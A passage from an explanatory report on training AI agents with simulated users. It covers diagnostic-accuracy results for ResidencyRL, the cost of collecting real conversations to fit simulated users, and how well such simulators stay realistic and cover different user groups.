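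The gains were not statistically significant on two AgentClinic benchmarks, which use other simulated patients. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.4 to 85.6 per cent on cases based on exam questions and from 53.5 to 60.0 per cent on cases based on hospital records. Liévin and colleagues describe transfer to real patients as an open question and call for tests with human actors and in clinics.

ResidencyRL does not necessarily conflict with the finding that basic role-play brought no improvement that people could detect. Its simulated patients withheld information and varied more, its judge knew the correct diagnosis, and its agent was a much stronger model. Any of these could have made the training more useful. People also had different tasks in the two studies, since the writers used the assistants themselves and the doctors only read what the assistants had done.

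### The cost of human data

Fitting a simulated user to real messages brings back part of the cost that simulation was supposed to avoid. Suh and colleagues could use existing conversations from WildChat, but a developer who wanted to simulate a realistic chair buyer would probably have to collect negotiations. At the earlier rate of $2.50 per ten-minute conversation, collecting as many conversations as UserLM-8b learned from would cost about $860,000, more than twice as much as the imagined training run with people. Simulating a buyer for a single kind of sale might require far fewer, and 10,000 would cost $25,000. But if the developer paid people to play the buyer, the simulated buyer would learn from people pretending to want a chair, not from real buyers.

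The developer can use the same simulated buyer in many training runs, as long as the buyer remains realistic. Its data, like any fixed log, don't cover tactics that only the new policy uses. The assistant trained with the fitted user kept its lead when tested with a model fitted to later conversations, which is somewhat reassuring. Suh and colleagues still warn that a simulated user must stay realistic as the policy changes, and suggest retraining it during training or starting simulated conversations partway through real ones.

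The human data also have to cover the people the agent will serve. Groups differed in the shop tasks, which suggests that a simulated buyer fitted to one group's messages could be a poor substitute for another group. Collecting messages from each group would add to the cost.
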